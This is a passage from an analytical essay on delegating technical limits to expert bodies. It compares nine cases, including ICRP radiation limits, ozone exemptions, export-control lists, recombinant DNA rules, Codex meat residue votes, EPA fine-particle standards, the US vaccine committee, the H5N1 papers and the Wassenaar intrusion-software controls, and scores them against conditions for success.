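The best evidence on cancer came later, from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since 1950, researchers have followed about 120,000 people, most of them survivors, and have estimated the survivors' doses from where they were when the bomb exploded. Above about 100 mSv, cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose. Below that, chance variation hides any effect, because many people die of cancer regardless of radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers.

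The effect of a low dose is hard to measure because a study would need so many people. Suppose each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 5 percentage points to a 20% chance of dying of cancer. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an exposed group and an unexposed group of the same size, researchers would need roughly 1,100 people in each group at a dose of 1,000 mSv, 100,000 at 100 mSv and 10 million at 10 mSv. Studies of workers have helped a little. In a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, cancer deaths rose with dose even among workers with a career total below 100 mSv. But no study can measure the effect of one or two millisieverts.

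ICRP dealt with this by assuming that risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. It set the slope at half that seen at high doses, since the body seems to repair some of the damage from small ones. This assumption, called the linear no-threshold model, implies that every dose, however small, adds some risk. Under this model, the added risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert for the whole population and 4% for workers, who include no children.

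The model gives a risk for every dose, but it doesn't determine which risk is too high. In its 1990 recommendations, ICRP compared four possible limits, assuming that a worker received the full dose every year from age 18 to 65.

| Dose each year | 10 mSv | 20 mSv | 30 mSv | 50 mSv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Career total | 0.5 Sv | 1.0 Sv | 1.4 Sv | 2.4 Sv |
| Chance of dying from it | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
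| Average loss of life expectancy at 18 | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

A worker who gets 20 mSv a year for 47 years accumulates 0.94 Sv, and 0.94 × 4% is about 3.8%, close to the 3.6% in the table's second column. ICRP then looked for the dose that was just short of unacceptable, an approach it called "inevitably subjective". It thought many people would find its existing limit of 50 mSv a year clearly too high. It chose a career total of about 1 Sv and set the limit at 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year.

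The old limit dated from 1977, when the estimated chance of death from exposure to 50 mSv a year was about 2.9%. By 1990, longer follow-up of the survivors and better estimates of their doses had raised that estimate to 8.6%. ICRP had also stopped trusting its earlier method of justifying a limit by comparing radiation work with fatal accident rates in safe industries. Those rates differ between countries and industries, and ICRP saw little reason to believe that society expects the same safety from all of them.

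The ICRP set the limit for the public at 1 mSv a year after considering exposure from birth to age 75, according to the Health Physics Society. At a risk of 5% per sievert, exposure at that limit for 75 years carries a lifetime risk of about 0.4%.

These limits are not especially strict. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration regards one death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk, according to Pappas, while a worker who spent a whole career at ICRP's limit would face a risk of 36 in 1,000. ICRP could accept this because it expected very few people to come near the limit. It combined the limit with a separate duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

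Governments adopted the limits recommended by ICRP, a charity, partly because there was no competing set, and a country that wrote its own would have had to defend it to its doctors and unions. The limits were also easy to adopt, since most radiation workers already received much less than 20 mSv a year. Governments rarely had to copy ICRP directly, because the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Labour Organization and the European Union all wrote the recommendations into their own standards, and the EU's directives bind its members.

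Regulators were less reliable in copying expert limits that were expensive to meet. In 1991 the NRC adopted most of ICRP's 1977 system, along with the newer limit of 1 mSv for the public, but declined to lower the limit for workers from 50 to 20 mSv. Its staff tried again after 2008, but the agency's commissioners rejected a lower limit for workers in 2012. In 2016 they dropped the wider revision, after most public comments had questioned whether the benefits justified the costs. Attempts to raise the limit also failed. Three petitions in 2015 asked the NRC to give up the linear model, partly on the theory that small doses are good for people, and to double the limit for workers. The NRC refused in 2021 because none of the main scientific advisory bodies supported the theory as a basis for regulation.

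### The 2025 order on radiation limits

A much stronger challenge came in May 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order described the linear model as lacking a sound scientific basis. It told the NRC to reconsider the model and ALARA, consider fixed limits instead, and finish within 18 months. The aim was to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050.

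The NRC published its proposal in July 2026 and kept the linear model. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency called the model the most appropriate basis for radiation protection and found no alternative that had scientific consensus behind it and was ready for use. The proposal also kept the annual limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, but it would abolish ALARA, which the Department of Energy had already removed from its own rules in 2025 without public consultation. According to ASNT, a society for industrial testing, the new rule could take effect in early 2027.

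Under the proposal, nuclear plant operators would not have to reduce public doses already below 0.25 mSv a year. Between 0.25 and 1 mSv, they could use a cost-benefit analysis to show that a further reduction wasn't worthwhile. Operators now aim to keep the dose from radioactive wastewater at or below 0.03 mSv, so the level that requires action would rise about eightfold. The annual limits, though described as unchanged, would also become more flexible. Workers could exceed some of them in a planned way if they stayed within a multi-year limit, and the NRC could allow higher public doses case by case.

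Experts disagree about how much this matters. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist whom Pappas interviewed, thinks operators had been driving doses as low as possible rather than as low as reasonably achievable. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, points out that public doses are now well below 0.25 mSv and doubts that they will stay there without pressure from the regulator. His worry seems justified, because ALARA, rather than the limit, kept most doses low. The savings are also small, at an NRC estimate of $9.53 million a year for the whole industry, when a single plant can cost more than $30 billion.

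The NRC complained that inspectors enforced ALARA inconsistently because nobody could tell when a dose was low enough. A limit in millisieverts avoids this problem, which probably helped the limits survive. The lack of a replacement for the linear model probably helped too. A president can order an agency to reconsider its science, but the agency still needs other science to derive a new number. The limits also survived because few operators wanted to go near them, so their survival doesn't show that they could withstand all political pressure.

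In 1928 ICRP met only one of the four conditions, a measurable endpoint, and that endpoint was crude. The regulated community has never been small, since it includes hospitals, universities and power plants in almost every country, but a badge records each worker's dose wherever they work. The science matured mainly because of the survivor studies, which ICRP didn't run. ICRP's own contribution was to improve the endpoint by introducing effective dose in 1977. This measure converts a dose to one organ, such as the lungs, into the whole-body dose that would carry the same risk, so that a single limit could apply to all organs. Governments came to rely on ICRP gradually, as they built nuclear industries and needed rules for them.

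### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In the ozone case, governments set the main limit themselves and gave experts a narrower question. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1990 governments agreed to phase CFCs out completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. After that, those countries could make or import new CFCs only for uses that the treaty's members accepted as essential.

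A use is essential if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no substitute is technically and economically feasible. A government that wants an exemption nominates a use and a quantity. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which has worked under terms of reference from the treaty's members since 1989, examines the nomination with the help of specialist committees. Under the decision that governs this process, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the panel advises on how much of the chemical the use requires and for how long, how users could limit emissions, whether existing stocks would be enough, and how to make substitutes available sooner. The governments then decide at their annual meeting.

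Halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, were an early test. Industrial countries had to stop making them by 1994, and several governments asked for exemptions. The panel found that most uses had substitutes and that the rest could rely on halon recovered from old equipment. Governments then agreed to allow no new production for that year. Asthma inhalers took much longer. CFCs propelled the drug into the patient's lungs, and manufacturers had to develop a new propellant and test it with each drug. The panel assessed the substitutes drug by drug, governments cut the exempt quantities as new inhalers reached the market, and the exemptions ended in the mid-2010s.

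Exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were much more generous. Governments had adopted a looser test for this chemical, and a use could qualify if losing it would significantly disrupt a market. American strawberry and tomato growers could meet this test fairly easily. In 2005, when industrial countries were supposed to have stopped using methyl bromide, the United States received exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The same panel applied both tests, so the difference came largely from the tests governments had set. The exemptions still shrank over the following decade, and the last American ones for growers ended around 2016.

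Many of the panel's experts work for companies with an interest in its conclusions. TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) opens with a disclaimer on behalf of the members and "the companies and organisations that employ them", and the panel's TEAP (2026) progress report carries a similar one. These experts would be hard to replace, because the engineers who know whether a new propellant works are mostly the ones developing it. In the simple model of delegation, the panel accepts some bias b in return for a much smaller error R. Employees of rival companies can correct each other, and a company that sells a substitute has good reason to dispute claims that no substitute exists. UNEP notes that the panel's terms of reference have also included guidelines on disclosure and conflicts of interest since 2012.

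The arrangement is still in use. At talks in July 2025, delegates relied on the panel's experts while negotiating draft decisions, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. They also discussed how to reorganize the panel.

Two conditions clearly held at the start. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone producing about a quarter, and production could be measured in tonnes. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the atmosphere, without relying on company or government reports. In 2018, they noticed that the concentration of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than it should have been. They traced a large share of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the government there acted.

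The science of the hazard was further along than in the radiation case, but it wasn't mature. Chemists had proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, and British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. But when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the hole. The treaty required regular scientific reviews, so governments could start with a 50% cut and tighten it when the evidence was stronger. They also secured much of the support from states after signing. A fund created in 1990 pays poorer countries for the cost of switching to substitutes, and restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty gave them a reason to join.

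### Nuclear and chemical supplier lists

Export controls are a weaker form of delegation, because the experts who draft the lists mostly work for the governments that adopt them. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would export and on what terms. These meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members. The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. It started in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and investigators found that some of the ingredients came from Western companies. Export rules differed from country to country, so a buyer could go to the country with the weakest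 rules.

Both groups solve this problem with technical specifications. For example, members of the Australia Group require an export licence for a chemical reaction vessel if it holds more than 100 and less than 20,000 litres and its inner surfaces are made of certain corrosion-resistant materials. An ordinary steel tank doesn't need a licence. A customs officer can apply the rule from a data sheet without knowing anything about nerve agents. Officials can still allow the export of a vessel that meets the specification, but they have to look at the buyer and the intended use first. The specification therefore triggers a safeguard, and the government makes the harder judgement of whether to trust the buyer.

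Neither group is based on a treaty. Members decide by consensus and then write the lists into their national laws. The arrangement holds because each exporter can see what the others are doing. In the Australia Group, a government that refuses a sale tells the other members, and they agree not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting that government. A company that loses an order this way knows that a competitor in another member country is unlikely to get it.

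Three of the four conditions held at the start. There were few exporters, the specifications were measurable, and the science was mature. Several of the governments had built such weapons and knew which equipment they had needed, but much of that knowledge was secret, so outside experts could not easily check the lists. The fourth condition, state buy-in, was strong among the founders and spread later. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction, and many countries outside the groups now use the groups' lists because they are the obvious ones to copy.

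The lists have sometimes failed. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had bought a lot of equipment that had civilian uses and wasn't on the nuclear list, and the group added a second list for such equipment in 1992. A small group of exporters can also enforce a limit only while its members are the only ones able to make the product. In the early 2000s, investigators discovered that a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, a country that belonged to neither group.

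Political pressure has affected the rules about buyers more than the technical specifications. In 2008, the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the rule that a buyer must accept international inspection of all its nuclear facilities, but the technical lists didn't change. Governments seem willing to let engineers set the specifications for steel and pumps, but they make the decision themselves when it concerns an ally.

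### Recombinant DNA

The cases so far suggest that the science can be incomplete when an expert body starts work. With recombinant DNA, there was almost no science of the hazard. In 1973, biologists in California showed that they could insert genes from one organism into a bacterium, which would then copy them. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some of their colleagues worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer, but nobody had any evidence for or against this.

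In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the recombinant DNA experiments that most worried the group. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that increased with the suspected danger. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976.

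The committee couldn't measure the danger, so it set rules for containment. It defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practice, to P4, with airlocks, sealed cabinets and showers on the way out. It added three levels of biological containment, based on how weak the host bacterium was. At the middle level, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive in natural conditions. An experiment's level depended mainly on where the DNA came from. DNA from primates required P4 with the middle level of biological containment, or P3 with the highest, because it was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people. DNA from other mammals needed only P3 and the middle level. The guidelines also banned a few kinds of experiment.

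These rules rested on guesses about what would prevent harm, but an inspector could check compliance by seeing whether a laboratory had an airlock and which strain it was using.

Researchers quickly gathered evidence about the risk. When volunteers swallowed the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it didn't colonise their guts. In 1977 a workshop of infectious disease specialists concluded that inserting foreign genes was very unlikely to make this strain capable of causing an epidemic. That year, biologists also discovered that animal genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that bacteria can't remove, so bacteria usually couldn't make working proteins from those genes. In a direct test funded by the NIH, researchers inserted the whole genome of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice, by mouth and by injection. The mice didn't become infected.

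The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times after that. By the early 1980s, most experiments with the standard strain needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt. The committee began as a group of scientists, but in 1978 the government enlarged it and added members of the public.

This case refutes the simple version of the claim that mature science must come first. Experts set limits before anyone understood the hazard, laboratories mostly obeyed them, and the committee revised them within three years. The limits were almost certainly too strict, but they did little damage beyond causing some delay and requiring some expensive laboratories. In the simple model of delegation, the experts' error R was hardly smaller than the legislature's error V in 1976, so asking them for a number gained little. Delegation helped because the experts could reduce R by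 running experiments and would notice when the answer changed.

It also helped that the evidence supported looser rules, which the regulated scientists wanted. Tightening loose rules would have been harder for the committee, as it was for ICRP with the US limit for workers. The hazard turned out to be small, so the case can't show that the containment would have worked against a dangerous organism. In 1978, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England died of smallpox, which had most likely escaped from a laboratory in her building.

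Three features of the early work made the rules easier to enforce, and later events give some idea of how much each one mattered.

Most of the work depended on public money. The guidelines bound institutions with NIH funding, and the NIH enforced them. When Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, he lost some of his grants. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, but most said they would follow them voluntarily. Congress was considering several bills to regulate the research, which gave companies a reason to comply, though none of the bills passed. Public funding therefore made enforcement much simpler, but for private companies the threat of a law may have been a partial substitute.

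The technique also spread slowly at first. It required trained molecular biologists, as well as purified enzymes and suitable bacterial strains that laboratories often got from each other. The leading researchers knew one another and had often trained together, and anyone who wanted credit for a result had to publish their methods. A laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, that had used a bacterial vector before the NIH certified it in 1977 destroyed the material and repeated the work. It is hard to separate the effect of slow spread from that of public funding, because the few laboratories that could use the technique were also publicly funded.

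The effect of physical containment is easier to judge, because the committee later reviewed an experiment without it. Scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria they had modified to protect the crop from frost. The committee approved the field test in 1983. Activists sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the NIH had not properly assessed its effect on the environment. The bacteria weren't known to be dangerous, and the committee had more experience than in 1976, but its approval was no longer enough for the test to go ahead. The first outdoor tests did not take place until 1987, after the Environmental Protection Agency had reviewed them. By then the government had divided most of the responsibility for biotechnology products among agencies with legal powers over pesticides, crops and drugs.

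## Cases in which expert limits were disputed or overridden

The four successful cases can't show what makes an expert limit fail, so this section covers five cases in which states fought over the experts' advice, ministers replaced the experts, or the experts set a limit that people could not apply consistently.

### Hormones and ractopamine in meat

Farmers in the United States and several other exporting countries give cattle growth hormones. European consumers turned against the practice around 1980, after a scandal in Italy over traces of a cancer-causing synthetic hormone in baby food and school meals. In 1982 the European Commission asked a group of veterinary scientists whether five other hormones were safe. The group found that they were, according to Dunlop, but the Commission moved to ban all five before the group had finished. It cancelled the group's last meeting and never published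 the report. The scientists broke their confidentiality agreements and presented their findings at a veterinary conference in 1987.

JECFA also judged the hormones safe if farmers used them properly. The resulting limits still needed approval from Codex, whose members are governments, and in 1991 Codex refused to adopt them. Resources' *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards* argued that this vote legitimized a "fourth criterion" of whether anyone needs the product, in addition to safety, efficacy and quality. Codex reversed its decision in 1995. JECFA's view of the hazard had barely changed, but the WTO had opened that January, and its rules gave Codex limits a role in trade disputes.

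| Year | Question before Codex | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | Postpone the debate on beef hormones | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| 1995 | Adopt limits for beef hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1995 | Postpone the debate on bovine somatotropin | 33 | 31 | 6 |
| 2012 | Adopt limits for ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 |
| 2023 | Adopt limits for zilpaterol | 88 | 49 | 11 |

The 1995 figures come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea voted against postponing a decision on the beef hormones but voted to postpone the one on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Iraq, Kenya and the United Kingdom did the reverse. The somatotropin limits were still waiting for adoption in 2012.

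Both sides also changed their positions on secret ballots. In 1995 the United States asked for a secret ballot, and the European Community's observer complained that secrecy cast doubt on the value of Codex standards. In 2012 the EU asked for one, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012).

The 1995 limits had some legal force, but not enough to change European policy. Earthjustice's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization* describes how a WTO panel used them against the EU's ban in 1997. The WTO's appeal judges upheld the main ruling in 1998 but gave the EU time for a new risk assessment, which could consider how well inspectors controlled the hormones in practice. The Commission then picked a second group of scientists, who concluded that all six hormones in the dispute posed an unacceptable risk, partly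 because farmers misuse them and export controls fail. The first group had answered a different question, because it had assessed meat from correctly treated animals rather than the meat that people might really buy. The EU kept its ban, accepted retaliatory tariffs, and in 2009 settled with the United States by opening a quota for hormone-free beef.

Ractopamine, a feed additive that keeps pigs lean, divided the scientists too. Supporters pointed out at the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2011) that JECFA had reviewed the limits three times. But EFSA could not derive an acceptable daily intake from JECFA's data, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012). JECFA had relied on a study of six healthy men, too few to show how the drug might affect people with heart disease. The American delegation considered the scientific issues resolved and attributed the opposition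 mainly to consumer concerns. This is partly right, but the United States was a leading exporter of the meat.

The United States allowed 30 parts per billion of ractopamine in beef and 50 in pork, while the Codex limit was 10, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. It had campaigned for a limit stricter than its own because any Codex limit would make it easier to challenge bans in China and the EU. The bans stayed in place, and in 2019 the meat companies Tyson and JBS told their American suppliers to stop using ractopamine so that they could sell pork to China.

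In 2012, the EU and others opposed even asking JECFA to assess zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, because the EU would block consensus whatever JECFA found. JECFA did assess it and found no evidence that residues within the proposed limits would harm consumers (Jukes, *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*, 2023). After Codex adopted the limits by vote in 2023, the EU said it would still refuse meat from treated cattle, and China called the use of a vote a failure of Codex (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023).

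Laboratories can measure these residues in parts per billion, so the endpoint was sound. The science was mature for the hormones and somewhat weaker for ractopamine. State buy-in failed because governments disagreed about whether safety was the only thing that mattered. Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, argues that Codex used to work like a club of food safety officials who sought consensus, and that the prospect of trade disputes pushed it towards majority voting. If so, giving the experts' limits more force also gave governments more reason to fight over them. But the WTO can't be the whole explanation, because Codex had already split over hormones in 1991, before the WTO existed.

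### Fine particles in American air

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across. They come from engines, power plants and fires, and people breathe them deep into their lungs. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a limit that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety, regardless of cost. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), a seven-member panel that Congress created in 1977, advises the agency on the science. The EPA can reject the advice if it explains why.

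Courts give weight to the advice of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC* even calls agreement with the committee necessary and sufficient for an EPA rule to survive a legal challenge, and suggests that this may be why its membership became politically contested. An administration that wants to change a limit has a strong incentive to replace the committee's members.

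In 2018 the first Trump administration disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists who had been advising the EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) on particle pollution. Most of them met anyway the following year and recommended lowering the annual limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. CASAC, then chaired by the consultant Tony Cox, reviewed much the same evidence, and most of its members saw too little reason to change the limit. The EPA kept it at 12 in 2020.

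The Biden administration dismissed CASAC in 2021 and appointed seven members, two of whom had served on the old committee, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. The new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority favoured 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11, according to Jones (2026), *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*. The EPA chose 9 in 2024. The majority favoured the same range as the specialists whom the previous administration had dismissed, so the change in official advice came more from the change in committee members than from new discoveries.

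The evidence was strong by the standards of environmental health. In 2017, for example, Harvard researchers found that deaths among about 61 million older Americans rose with exposure even below the limit of 12. Cox objected that such studies show an association and don't prove that cleaner air would prevent deaths. Observational research does have this problem, but most specialists think the many studies, combined with laboratory work on how particles damage the heart and lungs, are enough to establish that the particles cause deaths.

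In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the whole committee in what it called a "reset" (Michigan Public, 2025). The EPA said the aim was to reverse politicization under Biden. The seats stayed empty for more than 13 months. *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (EPA, 2026) lists the replacements: Cox, who returned as chair, two officials from state environmental agencies, employees of a steel company and a carbon black manufacturer, a statistician, and a doctor from a retina practice. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of them came from the academic researchers who usually dominate the committee. The new committee held its first public meeting in July 2026.

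While the committee had no members, the EPA tried to remove the limit through the courts. Industry groups and several states had challenged the 2024 rule, and the agency sided with them. It told the judges that it "confesses error" and asked them to strike down the rule, according to Mitchell Williams. It argued that the previous leadership had tightened the limit without a thorough review and had unreasonably ignored costs. In June 2026 the appeals court unanimously refused. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, points out that the request would have let the agency avoid the normal procedure for repealing a rule, which requires it to give reasons and face public comments on them.

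The limit of 9 was still in force in November 2026, but it was not secure. Industry groups asked the Supreme Court in August to review the decision (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). States also don't have to act on the limit until the EPA decides which areas exceed it. According to Jones, another court has given the agency until February 2027 to decide, and it has begun the work while saying it doesn't think anyone should implement the standard. Some areas may dispute the readings, because a common type of monitor may overstate particle levels. For an area close to 9, a small measurement error could decide whether the state has to produce a clean-up plan.

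### The US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and at what age. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually adopts its advice. Most private insurers must then cover the vaccine without charge, and a federal programme buys it for about half of American children. The committee's recommendations work much like numerical limits because they have clear legal consequences.

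On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He said that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust and that only replacing every member could restore it. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of them prominent critics of existing vaccine policy. In December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending that every baby get the hepatitis B vaccine at birth. If the mother tested negative for the virus, the parents would decide with a doctor. The CDC accepted the change.

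The recommendation to vaccinate all newborns against hepatitis B dated from 1991. About 90% of babies who catch the virus develop a lifelong infection, and reported acute cases among Americans under 19 fell by 99% between 1990 and 2019. Supporters of the change pointed to Denmark, which vaccinates only newborns at high risk. But Denmark tests almost all pregnant women, while the United States misses many, and a dose at birth protects babies whose infected mothers were never tested. The committee had little new evidence that the vaccine was harmful, but it gave more weight to parents' choice and to possible harms that researchers had looked for and not found.

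In January 2026 the government went further and cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children from 17 to 11. Kennedy's department made the change without a vote by the committee, even though he had chosen its members himself.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge in Boston suspended the January changes, the appointments of most of the new members, and the votes they had taken. He found that the government had probably broken the law on advisory committees, which requires a fair balance of views. By then other bodies had begun to replace the committee. The academy published its own vaccine schedule, groups of states issued joint recommendations, and the main association of health insurers promised that its members would keep covering the vaccines on the older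 list until the end of 2026.

Less prominent committees had less protection. Advisory Board's *Health policy roundup* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the CDC abolished the panel responsible for the handwashing, mask and isolation standards that most American hospitals follow, and that members learned of it more than a month later. In both cases the government withdrew its support although the science and the means of measurement had changed little.

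### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory substitute for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it had died. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, read both papers before publication. In December it recommended leaving out the details needed to recreate the viruses. The advice wasn't binding, but the NIH, which had funded the work, agreed with it, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* delayed publication, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* describes.

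At the end of March 2012 the board changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some clarifications. The board had good reason to reconsider, because the scientists had supplied more data and new findings about H5N1 in the wild suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The original plan also lacked a system for sending the withheld details only to people who needed them.

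But the members also read the same data differently. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's virus spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as its natural parent virus. Both readings were possible because the ferrets that caught the virus through the air survived, while those that received a large dose into the windpipe died. Toxicologists have a standard procedure for choosing between a rat study and a dog study, but the board noted that no specific guidelines existed for weighing the risks and benefits of such flu experiments.

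The Dutch government made the only binding decision, requiring Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending the revised paper to the journal. It granted the licence, and both papers had been published by June.

American officials have since rewritten the rules several times, but they still define the line in words rather than numbers. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a virus more transmissible, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The government may fund work that only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome, after an independent review. The policy sets no probability threshold for "substantial risk". Under a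 footnote, reviewers should also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so whether an experiment crosses the line depends partly on how much they value the result.

Enforcement is stricter than the definition. Scientists must stop and report within 24 hours if their work may have crossed the line, and those who fail to recognize that it has can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. These penalties will make scientists more careful, but they can't resolve disagreements between reviewers about which work is covered.

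The H5N1 dispute involved two laboratories, two journals and a government funder that followed the board's advice both times. A small community and a cooperative government were not enough to settle the dispute without a way to measure the danger.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on export controls for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. As in the nuclear and chemical supplier groups, members decide by consensus. In December 2013 they added controls on "intrusion software". European companies had been selling programs to authoritarian governments that used them to spy on dissidents, and members wanted officials to check buyers before the programs were exported.

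The definition covered software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections, in order to extract data or run outside instructions. Most of the controls applied to equipment and programs for creating or operating such software, but the controls on the technical knowledge needed to develop it caused the most trouble. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is real. Sending that program to a manufacturer abroad could now require a licence, and so could sharing details of an ongoing attack with colleagues in another country.

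In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls, but it shelved them after receiving more than 250 comments, most of them critical. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it couldn't be sure taking the results out of Japan would be legal. Meanwhile the Italian company Hacking Team, one of the sellers that had prompted the controls, obtained a general export licence from its government and kept it until 2016.

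Technical specifications like those that work for chemical equipment failed here because attackers and defenders use similar code. The main difference is whether the computer's owner has agreed. In 2017 the members exempted the exchange of knowledge for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. This helped security researchers, but the exemption depended on the purpose of an export, which a customs officer can't determine from a data sheet.

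The repair took four years, and it would be harder today because Russia, a member, has blocked most significant updates to the lists since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Other members have responded with matching controls outside the arrangement. In 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, with easier terms for countries that had equivalent rules, and the EU added similar items to its own list in 2025. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also includes Russia and decides by consensus, but it worked for decades because its members mostly wanted the same thing.

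### Nine cases compared

The table scores the first three conditions at the time the experts set the limit or the dispute began. It scores state buy-in at the later point when the limit became burdensome or unpopular.

| Case | Mature science | Measurable endpoint | Small regulated community | State buy-in | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation | No | Yes, but crude | No | Mostly | Held, though the US kept a looser limit for workers |
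| Ozone | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held and became stricter |
| Supplier lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly held |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes, for containment | Yes | Yes | Held, then relaxed |
| Growth promoters in meat | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Adopted, but large importers kept their bans |
| Fine particles | Yes | Yes | No | Depended on the administration | Limit in force, committee dismissed twice |
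| Vaccines | Yes | Yes | No | No | Overridden, then partly restored in court |
| Bird flu papers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Advice reversed within months |
| Intrusion software | Partly | No | No | At first, but not after 2022 | Narrowed, then updates stalled |

All four successes had a measurable endpoint and enough state buy-in, and each of the other five cases lacked at least one of these. Only one success, the supplier lists, started with mature science, while two of the disputed cases clearly had it. Three of the four successes had a small regulated community, compared with one of the other five.

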